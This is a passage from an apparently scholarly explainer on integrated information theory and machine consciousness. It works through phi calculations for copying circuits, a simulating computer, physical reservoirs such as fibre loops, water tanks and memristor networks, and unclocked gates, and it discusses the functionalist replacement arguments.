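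Neither unit has any integrated information alone, because with B fixed as background, A's next state does not depend on A's present state. The pair is therefore a complex.

In a one-way chain, B still copies A, but a coin toss sets A at every step. A still affects B, and the intrinsic information on the effect side is 0.5. However, cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing because it carries no signal, so the ratio p / p_cut is 1, its logarithm is 0, and φ = 0. The same is true of any system where signals cannot travel from every unit to every other, so a network whose signals only run forward has φ = 0 whatever its size and whatever it calculates.

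These numbers are not fully settled. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) revised the measure in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* because a perfectly deterministic system has no alternatives from its own perspective. They capped φ at −log₂ p, which is zero when the next state is certain. The table shows how this cap affects the copying pair when its units sometimes copy incorrectly.

| Chance that each unit copies correctly | φ in IIT 4.0 | φ after the 2025 revision |
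|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

Under the revision, φ for the pair that copies perfectly drops from the highest value to zero, and the peak, about 0.75, now lies near a reliability of 0.77. Mayner and colleagues found a similar peak of 0.427 at a reliability of 0.744 for a single unit that copies its own state. The one-way chain stays at zero because the revision can only lower φ.

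### The same behaviour from different wiring

The value of φ determines which units form a complex, but not how rich its experience is. To assess that richness, the analyst examines every subset of units in the complex. Each subset with its own irreducible cause and effect contributes a "distinction", and "relations" bind distinctions that concern the same units in the same states. Together, the distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure, which IIT identifies with the experience. The sum of their integrated information is a second measure, capital Φ.

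φ and Φ can differ greatly. In an example from the published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, six units in a ring copy their neighbours with slight noise. The ring is a complex with φ = 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65, because no group of units does anything that its members don't do separately. Another network of six units, with denser and more varied connections, has 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

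Behaviour doesn't reveal this structure. The same paper compares three circuits that could work as tollbooths, each opening a gate after eight coins. All three have three internal units and pass through eight overall states in the same order, but they differ in which unit responds to which. In the state that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, the first circuit has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64. The third has a φ of zero and splits into three separate units, because one of its units affects the other two but receives nothing back.

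A computational functionalist can say that the three circuits run the same computation, so any experience should be the same. Under IIT, the experience could differ, because the computation is a description of what the circuits do and experience depends on how they do it.

### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the method to a machine and its exact simulation in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised 2025). The target machine has four units, P, Q, R and S. The simulator is a stored-program computer made of 117 equally simple units.

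Marshall, Findlay and colleagues describe how the computer works in their research proposal, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. Four data registers hold the target's present state, and other units hold the program, which is the target's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several signals, uses the present state to look up the next state in the table. Buffers store the result until a clock lets the data registers load it. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, and the two then go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

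The target system is a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has φ = 0 and breaks into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. The results were much the same in all the system's states.

The zero is partly due to the clock. The clock sets the pace for the other parts, but in an ordinary design none of them affects it, so cutting the connections into it makes no difference, as with the one-way chain. Leaving out the clock would not be enough, because all the data still has to pass through the multiplexer. This bottleneck makes many different states of the computer lead to the same signal, so the present state of the whole gives little information about the previous one. In the published version of IIT 4.0, the largest complex in a six-unit network with a similar bottleneck has only two units.

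Findlay and colleagues then gave the computer a different system to simulate, four units that follow Rule 110, under which cells in a row update according to their neighbours. This system had a very different cause-effect structure from the first, but the computer's complexes stayed small and simple, because a new program changes what some units store without changing how the units are connected. In the abstract, they conclude that a computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons, without reproducing the experience.

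That conclusion extrapolates from a tiny machine of 117 units. Even this machine has more than 10³⁵ joint states, and Marshall and colleagues say they could analyze it only because its bottlenecks allow shortcuts. They argue that the same design could be scaled up to simulate anything without becoming more integrated, which is plausible as long as the bottlenecks remain. They limit the claim to conventional computers of this type, so it does not cover every possible digital machine.

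Under the 2025 revision, the target's φ would also fall to zero because both the target and the simulator follow fixed rules, so the contrast between them would disappear at this level of description. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to both systems in later work.

### Could the registers count as the machine?

An obvious reply is that the analysis looks at the computer in too much detail. Suppose someone ignores the other 113 units and checks only the four data registers, once every eight updates. Whatever state the registers were set to, they would go on to the same state that the target would reach from there. The table of probabilities would match the target's, and so would any quantity calculated from it.

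IIT allows longer time steps and larger units made up of smaller ones, and the right scale is the one that gives the highest φ. But each group of units must be more integrated than any smaller set within it. Otherwise, as Albantakis and colleagues put it, the theory would "make something out of nothing". To match the target, the computer would have to divide into four such groups, one each for P, Q, R and S. It can't, because the same multiplexer and program serve all four. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer fails to reproduce the target's structure even at coarser scales, because its integrated units don't correspond to the function it performs.

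The difference between the machine and its simulation rests entirely on IIT's rule about which groupings count as units. Someone who accepts any reliable grouping will find the same causal structure in both. There is a reason to limit groupings, since otherwise almost any large system could contain whatever structure an observer chose to find in it, but this does not show that IIT has chosen the right limit.

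As with the simulated target, a simulated reservoir's connections are stored numbers that a shared processor reads in turn, so IIT would analyse the processor and the memory.

*Integrated information theory* (2026), a recent assessment, stresses that calculating φ with software is only a tool for researchers and that IIT does not treat consciousness itself as algorithmic. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, compare consciousness with mass, which bends the space-time around it. They point out that a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer. The comparison clarifies IIT's position but can't establish it, because a functionalist would reply that consciousness is more like addition than gravity, and a computer that simulates addition really does add.

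### Silent systems and busy ones

According to both IIT and Llinás, a conscious brain needs no outside input. Tononi and Koch say that a neuron's contribution gets its meaning from its relation to the rest of the complex, so a face is as meaningful in a dream as in waking life. But Llinás thinks the brain's ongoing rhythms generate consciousness, whereas IIT assigns a structure to a system in a single state, even if nothing is happening in that state.

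The copying pair illustrates this. If it starts in state 10, it alternates between 10 and 01 forever. If it starts in state 00, it stays there, with both units off. The next state from 00 is also certain, its chance probability is also 0.25, and each cut has the same effect as before. So φ is the same for the silent pair as for the alternating one, in both versions of the measure.

A unit that is off still contributes to the causal structure because it could have been on, and the other units would then have behaved differently. A unit that can't change contributes nothing. The published version of IIT 4.0 illustrates this with a network of five units. When unit E is on, the network has 23 distinctions and a Φ of 22.26. When E is off but working, the network still has 23 distinctions and a somewhat lower Φ. When E is locked off, the complex shrinks to the other four units, with 14 distinctions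 and a Φ of 3.35, although all five units are in the same state as when E was off but working.

For a physical reservoir, losing the input signal is therefore very different from losing power. If the signal stops while the amplifier in a fibre loop keeps running, the light fades but the loop could still respond to a new disturbance. Without power, the amplifier can't respond to anything. An autonomous run has no special importance in IIT, because continuing activity by itself adds nothing to a system's causal structure.

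Tononi and Koch draw the same conclusion for the brain. A cortex in which almost no neuron fires could still support an experience, perhaps like the "pure" awareness without content that some meditators describe. If a drug prevented the same neurons from firing, the experience would vanish, although a recording of their activity would look the same in both cases. Under most theories, the two cases would feel alike or involve no experience at all. Nobody has yet produced a nearly silent cortex in a person who could report on it, and a meditator's report does not show how quiet the cortex was.

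There is better evidence for the opposite case, a busy system with a poor structure. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it move and speak badly but don't report any loss of consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum consists of modules that work largely independently. During a generalised seizure, the cortex is intensely active, but its neurons fire in step, which leaves few possible states, and the person is unconscious. Llinás's theory also accounts for unconsciousness during seizures, because it holds that consciousness requires activity that builds images of the world.

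Experimenters can test for something like this structure by disturbing the brain instead of only recording it. In one method, a magnetic pulse through the skull sets off activity in the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. In conscious people, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, it stays local or becomes uniform. An index based on how compressible the recording is separates conscious from unconscious states very reliably. IIT inspired the index, but the index does not measure φ, and a theory that requires rich activity across the brain could explain the same result.

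### Koch and neuromorphic hardware

IIT does not require living cells. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) say that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as people are. They say that conventional computers would not be conscious because of their architecture, "regardless of the software".

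Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who works with Tononi on IIT, holds that building a machine with human-level consciousness requires neuromorphic hardware, in which physical circuits connect and affect one another somewhat as neurons do. On his view, an electronic device with the brain's connections and dynamics would be conscious, but a perfect emulation of the same brain on a conventional computer would not. Biological naturalists also doubt that programs can be conscious, but Koch, unlike them, thinks a machine could be conscious without being alive or maintaining itself.

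A neuromorphic chip does not necessarily have the right causal structure, though. In Intel's Loihi chip, a single digital core updates up to 1,024 artificial neurons in turn using shared circuits, so it has a bottleneck much like that of an ordinary computer. The BrainScaleS system, which Marshall and colleagues suggest for future tests, has separate analogue circuits for its neurons. They propose programming a neuromorphic machine to reproduce a simple target and then comparing the two cause-effect structures. They think the machine could have little or no structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matches it.

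The absence of bottlenecks makes these machines better candidates for consciousness but also harder to analyse, because the shortcuts that worked for the 117-unit computer no longer apply. Marshall and colleagues suggest testing only the most promising states and cuts, or estimating φ from random samples, and checking these estimates on networks small enough for an exact calculation. Engineers know how an artificial chip responds to every input because they designed it, but they know less about how a reservoir such as a nanowire network responds, because nobody planned its wiring.

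### Does recurrent processing theory need physical loops?

Like IIT, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory gives loops a central role, though it mainly concerns vision. Signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the visual areas of the cortex. Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious, and that a person consciously sees something when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the exchange continues. Part of the evidence comes from masking experiments, in which a second picture follows the first so quickly that it disrupts the returning signals. People then often report not seeing the first picture, although the forward sweep took place.

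In a brain, the returning signals always travel along real nerve fibres, so these experiments can't show whether the fibres themselves matter or only the processing they make possible. There are therefore two ways to apply the theory to machines.

The first reading requires only that the algorithm be recurrent, meaning that it repeatedly applies the same operations to a state that carries over from one step to the next. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* because they assume computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. On this reading, a simulated reservoir is as recurrent as a fibre loop, though neither would be conscious for that reason alone.

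The second, physical reading requires loops in the hardware. Suppose engineers replace a recurrent network that runs for ten steps with ten layers of circuits, each feeding only the next. The output is the same, but no signal returns to a circuit it has left, so this reading excludes the machine. The unfolding argument against causal-structure theories, which a later section discusses, also starts from the possibility of replacing loops with chains.

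However, the physical reading of recurrent processing theory doesn't exclude ordinary computers, because a processor that writes its results to memory and reads them back forms a loop in the hardware. To rule out a simulated reservoir, a defender of this reading would have to add that the loops must directly link the parts that carry the different features of the picture. That is close to what IIT requires. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts the two theories on this point and explains that, for IIT, a serial computer simulating recurrence lacks the causal structure of the system it simulates. Recurrent processing theory doesn't need this added requirement, and its evidence from vision doesn't support it.

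## What would integrated information theory say about these three kinds of device?

Nobody appears to have published a value of φ for a reservoir, simulated or physical. According to the 2026 assessment *Integrated information theory*, by Barrett and colleagues, nobody has calculated φ for any real physical system. Researchers have exact values only for small models, such as the 117-unit computer. They use substitutes for everything else, and have tried two of these on reservoirs. The conclusions below about light, water and memristors are inferences from IIT's published rules, and the calculations are illustrations that neither the theory's supporters nor its critics have published.

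### The nearest measurements

Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, simulated reservoirs of 100 nodes, wired according to a map of the connections between 100 regions of the human cortex. Each reservoir learned to forecast a chaotic system, received 500 steps of the true series, and then ran for 1,000 steps on its own output. During this autonomous run, they measured

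ψ = I(ŷ(t); ŷ(t+1)) − Σⱼ I(xⱼ(t); ŷ(t+1))

Here ŷ is the forecast, xⱼ is the state of node j, and I(a; b) is the information that a carries about b. If ψ is positive, the forecast carries more information about its own next value than the individual nodes do in total. A negative ψ is inconclusive, because the sum counts information shared by several nodes more than once.

Tolle and colleagues tested 4,000 reservoirs with random settings on six chaotic systems. When ψ was positive, the median forecast success rate was above 80% for every system. When they selected reservoirs for accuracy over 3,000 generations, ψ rose, and selecting for ψ improved accuracy.

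These results show what good forecasters have in common, but they provide little evidence about φ. Tolle and colleagues calculated ψ by observing the reservoir as it ran, whereas calculating φ requires intervening in it. Their reservoirs were also programs, and changing a program's settings can raise ψ without changing any connections in the computer.

In *Complexity of brain-like signals in self-organised nanoscale networks*, Steel, Wagner and colleagues applied a steady 10 volts to a physical network of tin particles for 45 hours and recorded about 16 million jumps in current across six electrodes. The voltage supplied power but no varying signal, so the network generated this irregular activity autonomously. A memristive network goes quiet when the voltage is removed, but evidently not when it is held constant.

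They analysed the jumps with neural complexity, the measure that Fernando and Sojakka had applied to the bucket of water. It is based on integration, the sum of the entropies of the separate recordings minus the entropy of all of them together. Independent recordings have an integration of zero. In a worked example with four short recordings, the integration of all four is 0.887 bits. If integration rose linearly with group size, pairs would have 0.296 bits and groups of three 0.591, but the actual averages are 0.123 and 0.416. Adding the two shortfalls and dividing by the number of recordings gives a neural complexity of 0.087. A high value means that small groups are nearly independent although the whole is coordinated.

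The real recordings consistently scored higher than seven versions that Steel and colleagues scrambled in different ways. This is good evidence that distant parts of the network switch in a coordinated way, but weak evidence about consciousness because, as Steel and colleagues mention, other researchers found higher neural complexity during epileptic seizures and in Alzheimer's disease than in healthy brains. Two electrodes can also register a jump together because one gap feeds both.

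*Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators* (2016) applies a closer relative of φ to simulated oscillators. The method divides the system in two in every possible way, calculates how much more the whole predicts about its own behaviour than the two halves do, and takes the smallest result as the estimate. Researchers could do the same with recordings from a reservoir, but Marshall and colleagues warn that nobody has systematically checked such shortcuts against exact values of φ, so the shortcuts can't reliably test the theory.

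### A ring of light

The virtual nodes of a fibre loop influence one another in a one-way ring. Suppose, for simplicity, that each node is either bright or dim and copies its predecessor correctly with probability r. All N nodes then reach the expected next state with probability rᴺ. The weakest cut, after the correction for size, divides the ring into two halves. Only two connections cross the cut, however long the ring is, and IIT 4.0 gives

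φ = 2 rᴺ log₂(2r)

With N = 2, this reproduces the values for the copying pair. For loops of the sizes Antonik and colleagues used, it gives the values below, with the cap from the 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues applied in the last column.

| Nodes | Chance that each node copies correctly | φ in IIT 4.0 | φ after the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 1.81 | 0.14 |
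| 600 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 600 | 0.999 | 1.10 | 0.87 |

φ never exceeds 2 in IIT 4.0, and it stays below 1 after the revision. With 1% errors, the longer loop scores far lower, because 600 nodes almost never all copy correctly. Any shorter stretch of the ring is a one-way chain, for which φ is zero, so the whole ring would be the complex.

However, it is doubtful whether virtual nodes count as units. Whether the places in the fibre form a ring depends on the time step. After one slot, each place holds the light that was one place behind it, so each place affects the next. After a full round trip, each place holds its own light again, changed by the modulator, so at that time step the places are separate units that affect only themselves. The link from node 2 to node 3 in the reservoir equation comes from how engineers time the input and number the slots.

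The nodes also break Albantakis and colleagues' rule that a unit must be more integrated than any smaller set of parts inside it. In Antonik and colleagues' shorter loop, a slot takes up about 16 metres of fibre. Light at the front of that stretch has no effect on light at the back, so φ is zero for the stretch, and for shorter stretches too.

If so, any complexes IIT identifies would have to be in the electronics, and they would probably be small. In their overview of the theory, Tononi and Boly call the tiny complexes outside a brain's main one "ontological dust" and say that they would not be conscious in any meaningful way.

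### What the digital chip adds

Output feedback seems to change this picture completely. In the equation for the autonomous loop, each node acts on every node, including itself, through the trained weights, which gives 10,000 links among 100 nodes.

All of these links pass through the chip, which returns a single number as a voltage. If a candidate set contains only the light, the chip counts as fixed background and can't carry effects between nodes, so only the one-way ring remains.

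A set that includes the chip has the same two limitations as the 117-unit computer. φ is zero for any set that contains the clock, and a set without the clock must still send everything through one output. An output of 0.10, for example, could come from many different combinations of 100 brightness values, so it carries little information about which one produced it.

The chip therefore closes the machine's feedback loop without making the machine a causal whole. An analogue readout would replace the clock and the shared arithmetic, but its output would still be one voltage on one wire. Replacing digital parts with analogue ones would do little to raise φ as long as the feedback passes through a single wire.

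### Water and the conscious grid

Small neighbouring regions of a water surface push on each other, so a tank resembles a flat grid with connections in both directions. IIT's implications for such grids have been disputed since 2014, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the theory leads to the absurd conclusion that a simple error-correcting circuit, if large enough, would be far more conscious than a person.

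Tononi accepted the conclusion in a reply essay and went further. He argued that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, which only combine their neighbours' signals, would be conscious if it were large enough. Aaronson answers the essay point by point in *Giulio Tononi and Me*.

The grid has a high φ because it can't be cut in half without severing many connections. Halving a square of 10,000 gates severs about 100 connections, and halving a square of a million severs about 1,000, so Aaronson estimates that φ grows as the square root of the number of gates. A line of gates can be cut at a single connection, so its φ stays small at any length. In some more richly connected networks, φ can grow in proportion to the number of gates.

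Tononi argued that common sense is a poor judge of such results, just as it was when people thought that the Sun went round the Earth. He said theories should be tested against facts, such as that losing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness. Aaronson replied that any definition has to fit the clearest cases of what it defines, just as a new thermometer must be wrong if it shows boiling water as colder than ice.

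He also pointed out that the evidence from the cerebellum is less secure than it looks, because the cerebellum might have had a separate consciousness that the patient could not report. Scientists dismiss this idea because it is implausible, and they dismiss the conscious grid for the same reason. Defenders of IIT therefore can't count the cerebellum as a success without counting the grid as a failure. This objection seriously weakens one of the theory's main supports, although IIT's account of sleep and seizures is less exposed to it when people can later report what they experienced.

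One of Tononi's arguments concerns what it is like to look at a blank wall. The experience contains many locations, each at some distance and in some direction from the others. A grid of units has a matching structure. Barrett and colleagues explain that only connected patches contribute to the cause-effect structure, because a patch with a gap can be divided there without any loss. The connected patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions of the visual field. IIT's supporters have given a similar account of the feeling that time flows, based on units in a one-way chain.

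Aaronson answers that experiencing a wall is different from the wall having an experience. A rope also looks ordered from left to right, but IIT denies that a line of gates is conscious. The match between grids and visual space is still worth explaining, since parts of the visual cortex have grid-like connections. The match supports the idea that these connections shape experience in a brain that is already conscious, which is a much weaker claim than that any grid is conscious.

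If Tononi is right, a tank of water might have a bare experience of space. If virtual nodes were proper units, a fibre loop might have a faint experience of time passing. Tononi also says that a grid's causal relations hold whether its elements are on or off. A still tank would then be about as good a candidate for consciousness as a rippling one, and neither Fernando and Sojakka's motors nor the rhythm of vortices behind a cylinder would matter much.

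### How noise would break up the grid

Aaronson's estimates apply to an earlier version of φ, and noise has a larger effect in the newer versions. For a square grid of 10,000 perfect gates that follow a reversible rule, meaning that no two states of the grid lead to the same next state, φ is over 100 in IIT 4.0 and zero after the 2025 revision. If each gate sometimes makes an error, the revised φ rises to at most about 5, when three or four gates err at each step.

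With a 1% gate error rate, the chance that all 10,000 gates reach the expected state is practically zero, and so is φ for the whole. But a smaller patch of about 200 gates could reach a φ of about 3, so under IIT the gates would form many separate complexes.

The same reasoning suggests that a noisy tank would contain many small candidates for consciousness and no large one. Their boundaries would shift as the state of the water changed. Barrett and colleagues accept this kind of result, saying that IIT implies that space is tiled with substrates of at least a primitive consciousness. Replacing one large candidate with many small ones makes the conclusion about the tank less dramatic, but it does not answer Aaronson's objection. φ only determines where the complexes are, and even a patch of 200 gates has a vast number of connected subsets that could enrich its structure.

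### How large is a unit of water?

Real water has no gates, so someone has to decide how to divide it. Barrett and colleagues list three choices: how to divide the system into parts, how long to make the time step, and which states of each part to distinguish. IIT uses the combination that gives the highest φ.

That combination may not exist for water. If the surface is divided into 100 × 100 cells, a cut down the middle crosses 100 connections, and with 1,000 × 1,000 cells it crosses 1,000. Without noise, φ in IIT 4.0 would keep growing as the cells shrank, until each contained only a few molecules and could no longer be described as part of a water surface. Smaller cells are also noisier, so φ might peak at some larger size, but nobody has worked out where.

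The time step determines which cells in the tank affect one another. Ripples travel at least about 23 centimetres a second. In a millisecond, a ripple moves about a quarter of a millimetre, so a cell a centimetre wide affects only its immediate neighbours. In the fifth of a second between two frames of Fernando and Sojakka's camera, a ripple covers at least 4 or 5 centimetres, so each cell affects dozens of others.

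Two observers could get different values of φ for the same memristor if one describes its states by conductance and the other by resistance, because IIT assumes at the start that all states are equally likely. Suppose the conductance can range from 1 to 10 units. If all conductances are equally likely, the midpoint is 5.5, so a conductance of 3 is in the lower half. Resistance is the inverse of conductance, so it ranges from 0.1 to 1. If all resistances are equally likely, the midpoint is 0.55, which corresponds to a conductance of about 1.8, so a conductance of 3 is in the upper half.

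Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, conclude that the theory needs an agreed way of measuring differences between configurations, because otherwise the result depends on the observer. They think this problem may be solvable, because mathematicians solved a similar one for the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how unpredictable a system is. Its value also depended on how one divided up the states, so they took the upper limit over all possible divisions.

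Another option is to do without units. Barrett (2014), in *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, proposes that consciousness arises from the information intrinsic to a fundamental field, such as the electromagnetic field. There is no formula for this information yet, so Barrett declines to say how much of it a photodiode, or anything else, generates.

A theory based on fundamental fields could rank the devices differently. The light in a fibre and the voltages in a memristor both involve the electromagnetic field. The height of a ripple is not a fundamental field, so the grid that makes water look promising would have no special status, and only the fields that hold the molecules together would count.

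### Memristors apart and together

Memristors are easier to divide into units because each device or junction has a definite place and its own internal state. The devices in the Michigan array did not influence one another, so any set of two or more has a φ of zero. A single memristor affects its own later state, so it might count as a complex with one unit.

The 400 states in Zhong and colleagues' speech test came from one memristor at different moments. IIT analyses a system in its present state, so the analysis would include only one device. The slots of light in a fibre at least exist at the same time.

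Two junctions in a nanowire network can form a whole if they share a voltage. Suppose again that two junctions, A and B, share 1 volt in series. If only A has a filament, A receives 0.09 volts and B receives 0.91. If both or neither have one, each receives 0.5. Suppose that only A has a filament now. For illustration, let the probability that a junction has a filament at the next step be 0.9 at 0.91 volts, 0.5 at 0.5 volts and 0.1 at 0.09 volts.

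The most likely next state is the reverse of the present one, with a filament only in B. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a random signal replaces the influence of each junction on the other, the chance that either junction ends up as expected is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The probability of the whole state falls to 0.49, and the loss is

0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.49) ≈ 0.59

On the cause side, the loss is only about 0.45, because other earlier states could also have led to the present one. IIT 4.0 uses the smaller of the cause and effect values, so φ is about 0.45. The revised limit lowers it to 0.30. If each junction has its own 1-volt supply, neither affects the other, and φ for the pair is zero.

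φ is also zero if the voltage is switched off, because both filaments then dissolve whatever the other junction does. This matters for an autonomous run. Where the input signal is also the power supply, ending it destroys the causal whole as well as the activity. Under a constant voltage, as in the experiment by Steel and colleagues, the junctions can still affect one another.

A large nanowire network has nothing like the multiplexer of the 117-unit computer, and Caravelli and colleagues explain that a single switching gap affects voltages throughout the network. Of the devices described so far, a powered nanowire network therefore seems the best candidate for a single large complex.

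Not every such network would qualify. In a particle network near its critical point, a few gaps may be all that joins two large groups. Cutting the network at those gaps would change little, so each side might be a separate complex under IIT. At the other extreme, few junctions in the densest network of Xu and colleagues received enough voltage to change, and a unit that can't change adds nothing to φ. φ would probably be highest at an intermediate density, where their simulations also showed the greatest variety of outputs.

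The review *From cacophony to hierarchy*, published in September 2026, favours memristors for a different reason. In an ordinary computer, data must travel between the memory and the processor, which creates a bottleneck. A memristor stores and processes data in the same place, which the review suggests "may create a more integrated intrinsic causal structure".

Integration depends on whether the state of one device changes what happens to the others. Storing and processing data in one place is not enough, because each memristor in the Michigan array does both, yet the array is no more integrated than a set of unconnected components. The review gives better signs of integration in its discussion of larger modules. A change to one part should alter the whole pattern of activity, and cutting key links should destroy the system's coherence as well as some local function. Experimenters could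 test both on a nanowire network without calculating φ, by forcing one junction open or closed and recording the voltages elsewhere.

### The same network in gates and in a program

A recurrent network built from logic gates shows that natural materials have no inherent advantage over digital electronics under IIT.

An engineer can build a network of 10,000 on/off units, each depending on two others chosen at random, with one gate per unit, one wire per connection and no clock. Each gate then responds as soon as its inputs change, and the circuit's causal graph is the same as the network's graph. Any cut into equal halves would almost certainly sever thousands of connections, whereas a square grid of the same size can be halved by severing about 100. By this measure, the digital circuit is a better candidate for a large complex than the water, the light or perhaps the nanowires.

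Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence? A Framework for Classifying Objections and Constraints* that one can reject computational functionalism and still accept that digital systems could be conscious if their hardware has the right architecture. Under IIT, unclocked gates would be an example of such hardware.

The gates would still need some randomness under the 2025 revision. Mayner and colleagues suggest it could come from chance events at the smallest scale, from grouping small parts into larger units, or from fluctuations in the surroundings. Heat and tiny voltage variations affect when a signal reaches a gate, so an unclocked circuit would have some noise, though perhaps too little to raise φ much.

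IIT defines causal power by what would happen in states that the system is not in. Hinrichs and colleagues argue that physical noise lets a system explore such states, while a digital simulation leaves them unexplored. But IIT does not require these states to occur, which is why silent neurons can contribute to consciousness in the theory. If noise did matter in the way they suggest, it would also matter for the unclocked gates, which are noisy too.

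Suppose an ordinary computer runs the same network as a program, including the delays in the wires, and produces the same outputs. As with the 117-unit computer, φ for the whole is zero, so IIT would treat two digital machines with the same outputs very differently.

An FPGA is an intermediate case and harder to judge. It can give every unit of the network its own gate and register, with no multiplexer or shared processor between units, and use a clock only to update them all together. If one tick of the clock counts as one time step, the registers affect one another exactly as the units of the network do. A register might also pass the test that a stretch of fibre fails, because it holds its value through gates that feed back into each other. But the registers can't change between ticks, and it is unclear whether IIT's rules allow them to count as units if a clock outside the set controls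 when they change. A version with four registers would be small enough for an exact calculation.

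## Could a simulated reservoir have everything that matters for consciousness?

Under IIT, a program does not have the causal structure of the network it simulates. Functionalists think organisation is what matters, and their best-known argument is a thought experiment in which a human brain is turned into a machine one neuron at a time.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The philosopher David Chalmers popularised the argument in the 1990s. In it, surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then replace another, and continue until no neurons remain. The person talks and acts as before. If chips can't support experience, the person's experience must disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a full visual world and nothing. If it faded, someone halfway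 through would see a tomato as pale pink and sincerely call it bright red, while reasoning normally. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible. He concludes that experience depends on functional organisation, the pattern of causal relations among the parts, whatever the parts are made of.

A second version tests whether the chips could produce a different experience, such as blue in place of red. Surgeons install a chip copy of a visual circuit beside the original, with a switch between them. If the experiences differed, flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's colours alternate, but the person would never notice, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain.

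Chips that replace neurons one for one keep the brain's wiring, so a supporter of IIT can accept that the person stays conscious. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) changes the procedure so that the neurons end up simulated in a program. Tiny devices send each replaced neuron's input to an outside computer, which calculates the neuron's response. Once two connected neurons are both in the computer, their connection is simulated too, so the physical loops disappear one by one. IIT implies that the person's experience fades as this happens.

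Shanahan imagines that the patient is Tononi, and that nobody has told him about the procedure. The simulated Tononi still argues against functionalism and insists that he is conscious. When he sees a scan of his own head, he has to distrust the scan, deny that he is conscious, or drop his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would drop the objection. In another version, Tononi can earn $10,000 by letting someone switch him to the simulation, torture him, erase the memory and switch him back. If the simulation feels nothing, he would earn the money without suffering, but Shanahan doubts that even the most committed supporter of IIT would agree.

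A refusal would prove little, since someone who is 95% sure the simulation feels nothing still has good reason to avoid a 5% chance of torture. Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is more troubling for IIT. Signals among Tononi's neurons cause him to say he is conscious, and equivalent signals in the program cause his twin to say the same. The amount of integrated information plays no part in causing either statement. Tononi can reply that his certainty comes from having the experience, not from whatever caused his words, but his twin would give the same reply.

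Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) rejects the replacement argument at its first step, because a chip that copies a neuron's electrical firing leaves out most of what a neuron does. He compares the chip to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but does not release the hormones that a real heart does. On his view, replacing the neurons removes the metabolism that experience requires, so it is unsurprising that experience disappears. Chalmers could answer that if the missing chemistry affects what the person thinks and says, the chip has to copy those effects too. If the chemistry has no such effect, Lerchner has to accept that the person loses all experience without noticing, which is strange but not contradictory.

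An engineer could carry out the same procedure on a nanowire network. They would first replace each junction with an adjustable resistor and a small circuit that sets its conductance by the junction's own rule. Voltages would still spread through real wires. A computer could then replace the wires too by solving Kirchhoff's equations, leaving only a program. However, Chalmers's argument can't show that nothing was lost, because it relies on the idea that a person being badly wrong about their own experience is implausible, and a reservoir has no beliefs about its experience. The argument applies to reservoirs only indirectly. If organisation is what counts in people, a reservoir's material gives it no advantage over a program with the same organisation.

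### What counts as the same organisation

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) distinguish four relations. A program simulates a memristor if someone interprets one of its numbers as the memristor's conductance. It implements the memristor's rule if its physical states change in step with the rule for every permitted input and disturbance, not just along one recorded run. It realises the rule if those states are also real distinctions in the machine that affect what it does next, rather than groupings chosen by an observer. Only another device with the same physical make-up duplicates the memristor. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is computational, it requires realisation.

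They illustrate this with a machine that has two registers, x and y, each holding 0 or 1:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

The input is u, the output is x, and ⊕ is XOR. Suppose both registers start at 0 and the input is a single 1 followed by zeros. The registers go through (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) and so on, and the output alternates forever, which is about the simplest form of self-sustained activity. Without input, the machine is the pair of copying units used earlier to illustrate IIT.

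Kanai and Ma compare four devices that can produce this output. The recurrent device overwrites the same two registers at every step. The unfolded copy has a new pair of cells for each step, so 20 steps need 42 cells, and no signal returns to a cell it has left. The lookup table lists the output for every possible input sequence, more than a million for 20 steps. The trace player stores the output of one run and plays it back.

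| Device | Correct output for other inputs? | Effect of holding y at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent device | Yes | One intervention on one register changes everything that follows |
| Unfolded copy | Yes, up to its last step | Someone has to hold a separate cell for every step |
| Lookup table | Yes, for the sequences it lists | The table contains no y to hold |
| Trace player | No | The player contains no y to hold |

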